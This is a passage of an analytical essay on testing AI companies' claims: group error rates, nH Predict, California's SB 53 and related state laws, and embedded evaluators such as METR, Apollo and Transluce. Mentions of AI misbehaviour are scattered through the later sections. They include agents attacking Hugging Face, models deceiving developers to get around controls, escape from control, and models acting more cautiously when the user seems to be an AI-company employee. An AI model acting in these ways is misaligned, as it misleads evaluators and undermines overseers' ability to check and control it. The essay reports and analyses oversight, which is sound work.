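The figures for each group matter because an average can hide large differences between groups. A system that is right 90% of the time overall might be right 97% of the time for one group and 65% for another, if the second group makes up about 22% of the people it judges. It can be reasonable for a system to make one kind of error more often than the other. Wrongly denying food aid to a hungry family is worse than giving it to one that could manage without, so a good system might wrongly grant aid more often than it wrongly denies it.

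The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle whether the claim is true. To see why, suppose a lender scores 100 people in each of two groups and lends to everyone with a good score. In both groups, 80% of people with good scores and 20% of people with poor scores would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with good scores | 75 (60 would repay) | 25 (20 would repay) |
| People with poor scores | 25 (5 would repay) | 75 (15 would repay) |
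| Wrong decisions | 20 | 20 |
| Reliable borrowers whom the lender refuses | 5 of 65 (8%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |

The score means the same thing in both groups, and the lender makes the same number of mistakes about each. Yet it refuses 43% of the reliable borrowers in group B and 8% of those in group A. Cofone and Strandburg say this kind of pattern strongly suggests a problem with the system's design, and cite COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In this example, the pattern arises because the groups differ in how many people would repay. The lender could offer that as an explanation, but a regulator could still ask whether better data would identify more of the reliable borrowers in group B, and whether society should accept the result in the meantime.

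Cofone and Strandburg overstate what error rates show when they write that equal error profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased. Errors can be measured only against a record of the right answers, and that record may be biased. They acknowledge elsewhere that COMPAS's designers used rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, although police arrest some groups more readily than others. Sometimes there is no record, as when a lender refuses applicants and never learns whether they would have repaid.

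They suggest estimating errors from test data or from a closer review of a sample of cases. If neither is possible, the outcomes for each group are still available. For chatbots and agents, where there may be no simple yes or no to count, they call for comparable measures but leave most of the details open. Readers also need to check what "false positive" means, because Cofone and Strandburg define it as an undeserved benefit to the person but switch to the opposite meaning when they discuss software that predicts crimes.

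Cofone applies these ideas to nH Predict, a system that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool", but the news site STAT found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the system's predictions. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusals of such care more than doubled after the system's introduction. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over policies, training materials and other internal documents.

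According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Cofone concludes that the system was making errors on a large scale. The appeals alone don't prove that, because the patients with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal. These figures don't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

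They do justify asking the company to find out. If doctors reviewed a random sample of 400 refusals that nobody had appealed, they could estimate the share of wrong ones to within about five percentage points. The review would take some of their time, but they wouldn't need to understand the algorithm.

### Two claims put to the test

The five questions have different kinds of answers for Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the black box problem was solved than for OpenAI's claim that it could not correct a person's data.

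| Question | "The black box problem is solved" | "We cannot correct data about a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the system? | Internal computations, on the usual meaning of "black box" | Either the model's weights or the chatbot's answers |
| What would it take to find out? | Does not arise, since the firm claimed knowledge | Research for the weights, ordinary engineering for the answers |
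| The same to everyone? | Yes, to American and British legislators | Consistent about the weights, but regulators also heard about partial fixes |
| Predictions or attempts? | None, and no named advance | A record of the fixes that OpenAI had tried would help |
| Who agrees at a cost? | Nobody, and the firm's own partner conceded that it was untrue | OpenAI's own account of its fixes counts against the broad version |

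The firm's claim fails the fourth question. The firm named no advance, so outsiders had nothing to check, and the claim was therefore an overstatement when the firm made it.

The firm's motive provided little evidence for or against the claim. An outsider who had given the claim a 5% chance of being true, and who thought the firm as eager as the maker of the stroke system, should have raised that to about 6% after hearing the firm make it. The third question did not help, because the firm repeated the same mistake to both audiences, and consistency is weak evidence of truth.

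OpenAI's claim needs to be split in two, because the second question has different answers for the model's weights and the chatbot's output. Only the narrow claim, about the weights, is credible. An outsider applying the five questions to public documents can't tell whether the broad claim was already wrong in April 2024.

### When there is no verdict

A result from Bayes' rule is only as good as the guesses that go into it. If the competitor's engineer would praise a bad system with probability 0.3 instead of 0.05, perhaps because its maker has secretly offered him or her a job, the manager's belief should rise to 0.82 rather than 0.97. An outsider who can't tell which guess is closer should give the range, 0.82 to 0.97.

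Some of the questions also require a little expertise that the outsider lacks. Choosing a fair comparison for a prediction is hard, and some researchers have fooled themselves by choosing an unfair one. Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other's objections, because an expert who always has an answer may know more than one who never does. But he warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression.

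Sometimes only the developer can test a claim. If a company says it can read the intentions of a model it hasn't released, outsiders, including rival companies, can't choose the test questions or repeat the work. They should call such a claim unsupported for now, but not false.

There may also be no single answer. Asking the first question can show that two researchers who disagree about how readable models are have measured different things, but it can't settle which measure should count as "understanding".

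The hardest case is a company that says it has no figures, because an outsider can't tell whether it chose not to find out or is hiding what it knows. Someone who had put these questions to a cigarette company in 1956 could have learned that independent evidence against smoking was strong and that the company had produced nothing to match it, but not that one of its own chemists had just found cancer-causing compounds in the smoke.

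## Rules and access that make false claims costly

Governments can make concealment like the cigarette companies' less profitable by punishing false statements, requiring companies to test their products and report the results, or giving outsiders access to the companies. By late 2026, American states and AI companies were trying all three. Each approach discourages only some misstatements.

### California's ban on false statements

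California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law covers developers that use more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train a model (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not misrepresent whether they follow it.

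The ban applies to overstating and understating alike. A developer would break it by claiming safeguards that it never built, or by saying it had no sign that a model could help make a biological weapon when its own tests had found one. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and it must involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The law doesn't cover a false claim about how often a chatbot gets birthdays wrong. It also doesn't cover statements by people who don't develop frontier models, so it wouldn't prevent another letter like the one Andreessen Horowitz sent about black boxes.

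The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill. The exemption rightly protects honest mistakes, because researchers are often wrong about their models. It also means the state will probably need internal documents or a witness to show that a developer knew a statement was false.

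The fine is small for companies of this size. Suppose a false statement earns a developer $G$, the state has a probability $p$ of proving its case, and the developer pays a fine $F$ for each of $n$ violations. The statement pays if

$$G > p \times n \times F$$

If a false statement earns $10 million and the state has a 10% chance of proving its case, a $1 million fine deters the developer only if the court counts at least 100 violations. With the original $10 million fine, ten violations would have been enough. Damage to the developer's reputation adds to the deterrent. SB 53 also prohibits smaller developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause names only large developers and sets no fine for smaller ones.

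Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the best source of evidence may be the developer's own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not stop them from reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections do not cover reports to journalists. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the protections, although contractors may see the same test results as employees.

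One objection on the LessWrong page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban on lying gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption makes this less likely, since a sincere and reasonable warning remains legal even if it turns out to be exaggerated. But the ban can't stop a cautious lawyer from telling a chief executive to say nothing in interviews.

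### Duties to test, publish and report

SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to stay silent when it releases a model, because the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The developer designs those assessments itself, but it must write down how it sets danger thresholds and then do what it wrote. It risks a fine if it promises a test and skips it, though it can still promise very little. It must also state how far outside evaluators took part, and it can comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

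Economic theory suggests that a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Requiring testing as well would prevent this, but SB 53 does so only partly because it doesn't specify the tests. The law therefore makes bad results harder to hide, but developers can still profit from choosing easy tests.

According to the same legislative analysis, lawmakers removed assessments of models that developers use only internally from public disclosure. Developers instead send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A developer that publicly plays down the danger of an unreleased model might therefore contradict what it has told officials in confidence.

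Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, partly because lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody has reported that the attack injured anyone or did a billion dollars of damage. It would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the report would be exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the public will get an annual summary with the names removed.

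New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). It also allows only 72 hours for incident reports, a shorter deadline than California's. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out this difference when both laws were still bills. A shorter deadline gives a company less time to settle on a convenient story, but it also means that an honest company will often have to report that the cause is not yet known. That would be a poor excuse a month later, so regulators will learn more from how the company's account changes than from its first report.

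Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who reads a company's records can find out that it never ran the tests it described, while someone who reads only a published summary can't. But an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework won't flag a framework that is too lax.

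All these laws leave a lot undisclosed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help to run, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. In the edition of December 2025 the average was 40, down from 58 the year before:

| | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM (highest) | 95 |
| Average, 2024 | 58 |
| Average, 2025 | 40 |
| xAI and Midjourney (joint lowest) | 14 |

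Part of the fall may reflect the new questions and companies added to the index in 2025. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes a question that a developer's staff can answer: which of seven methods, such as crawling the web, licensing, or collecting data from its own products, the developer used to obtain training data. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, though IBM isn't competing to build the most powerful chatbot and may have less to lose. The index gives companies credit for disclosing information, which is a weaker test than checking whether the information is true.

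### What outsiders may see at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

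On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI systems. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

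METR's first results from this access appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can check little of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster.

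The access still exposed an overconfident public claim that a ban on false statements would probably have missed. In August Anthropic had told the public in a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which METR was able to read. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so a court would probably find it reasonable, but it left readers more confident than the company was.

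In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low in mid-July, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These details come from the groups' announcements and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

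| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
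| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks; can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The insides of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

This is less than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz recalls that Altman pledged the same employee-level access as Anthropic, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to that. Safety researchers said much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule on internal models matters most for false claims. If OpenAI played down a danger in an unreleased model, Transluce could know the claim was false but be unable to contradict it in public. It would give its full findings to a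 safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them privately.

The groups did win the right to describe what they could not see or publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This matters because bad news is easiest to hide when nobody knows that anything is missing. Readers who know that OpenAI withheld a particular result can ask why, and draw their own conclusions if the answer is poor.

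### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing from AI companies. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one developer.

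Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Goodfire's position is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but a company that might receive another offer, or that sells its services to the firms it examines, still has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

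As with drug studies that manufacturers sponsor, payment is a reason to read a report more carefully but not to dismiss it.

An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access, unlike a bank examiner, whom the bank can't turn away. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

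*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at will, and its people are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

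The strongest of these points is that METR can't compel anyone to do anything. The social ties are a fair worry too, but METR's November reports are some evidence that it hasn't been captured. A captured evaluator is unlikely to have announced that its host removed most of the best evidence, or suggested that the host's public wording could have been more informative. Those criticisms were mild, though, and the reports also concluded that risks were low. Nobody has yet seen what METR would do, or what Anthropic would allow, if the evaluators found something that threatened a major product.

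### The White House accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are set.

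The commitments are voluntary. A company that misses the deadline will be embarrassed, which may be enough pressure while the White House is paying attention, but the accord includes no fines for false claims. It also lets a company meet a broad promise with a narrow arrangement. OpenAI says its November agreements meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, even though the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised earlier.

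Two weeks before the accord, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can't change how companies behave without standards for measurement, a way to report failed checks outside the company, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The same article reports that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require embedded evaluators. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

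### Secrets, leaks and missing records

Some secrecy is justified, for instance about how to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and every outside group with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry ideas to rivals. Reuters reports that the talks covered having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Watching the evaluators would discourage leaks, but it would probably also discourage employees from speaking frankly.

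The same fact, such as how fast a company's models are improving, can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The public can learn something new even from a report with gaps, as it did from METR's. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, therefore goes too far when he tells Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise for the documents it requires. Developers may redact them to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a court or regulator could compare it with the redacted one.

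Auditors may also fall behind the technology. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and such people are scarce. Developers release important models several times a year, so an annual audit in Illinois may examine a model that most customers have stopped using. Krywko describes tests by Transluce in which models behaved differently depending on who the user seemed to be, and were more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. The differences were small on average, but an evaluator working inside the company may be testing the model under the conditions in which it behaves best.

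Companies may respond to these rules by writing less down. SB 53 requires developers to keep what they redact, but that can't preserve concerns that engineers never recorded. Evaluators who work alongside employees can ask about those concerns, which is one of the best reasons to give them access. Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are weakest on this kind of unwritten information. If an OpenAI engineer mentions a worry that appears in no document, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer said.
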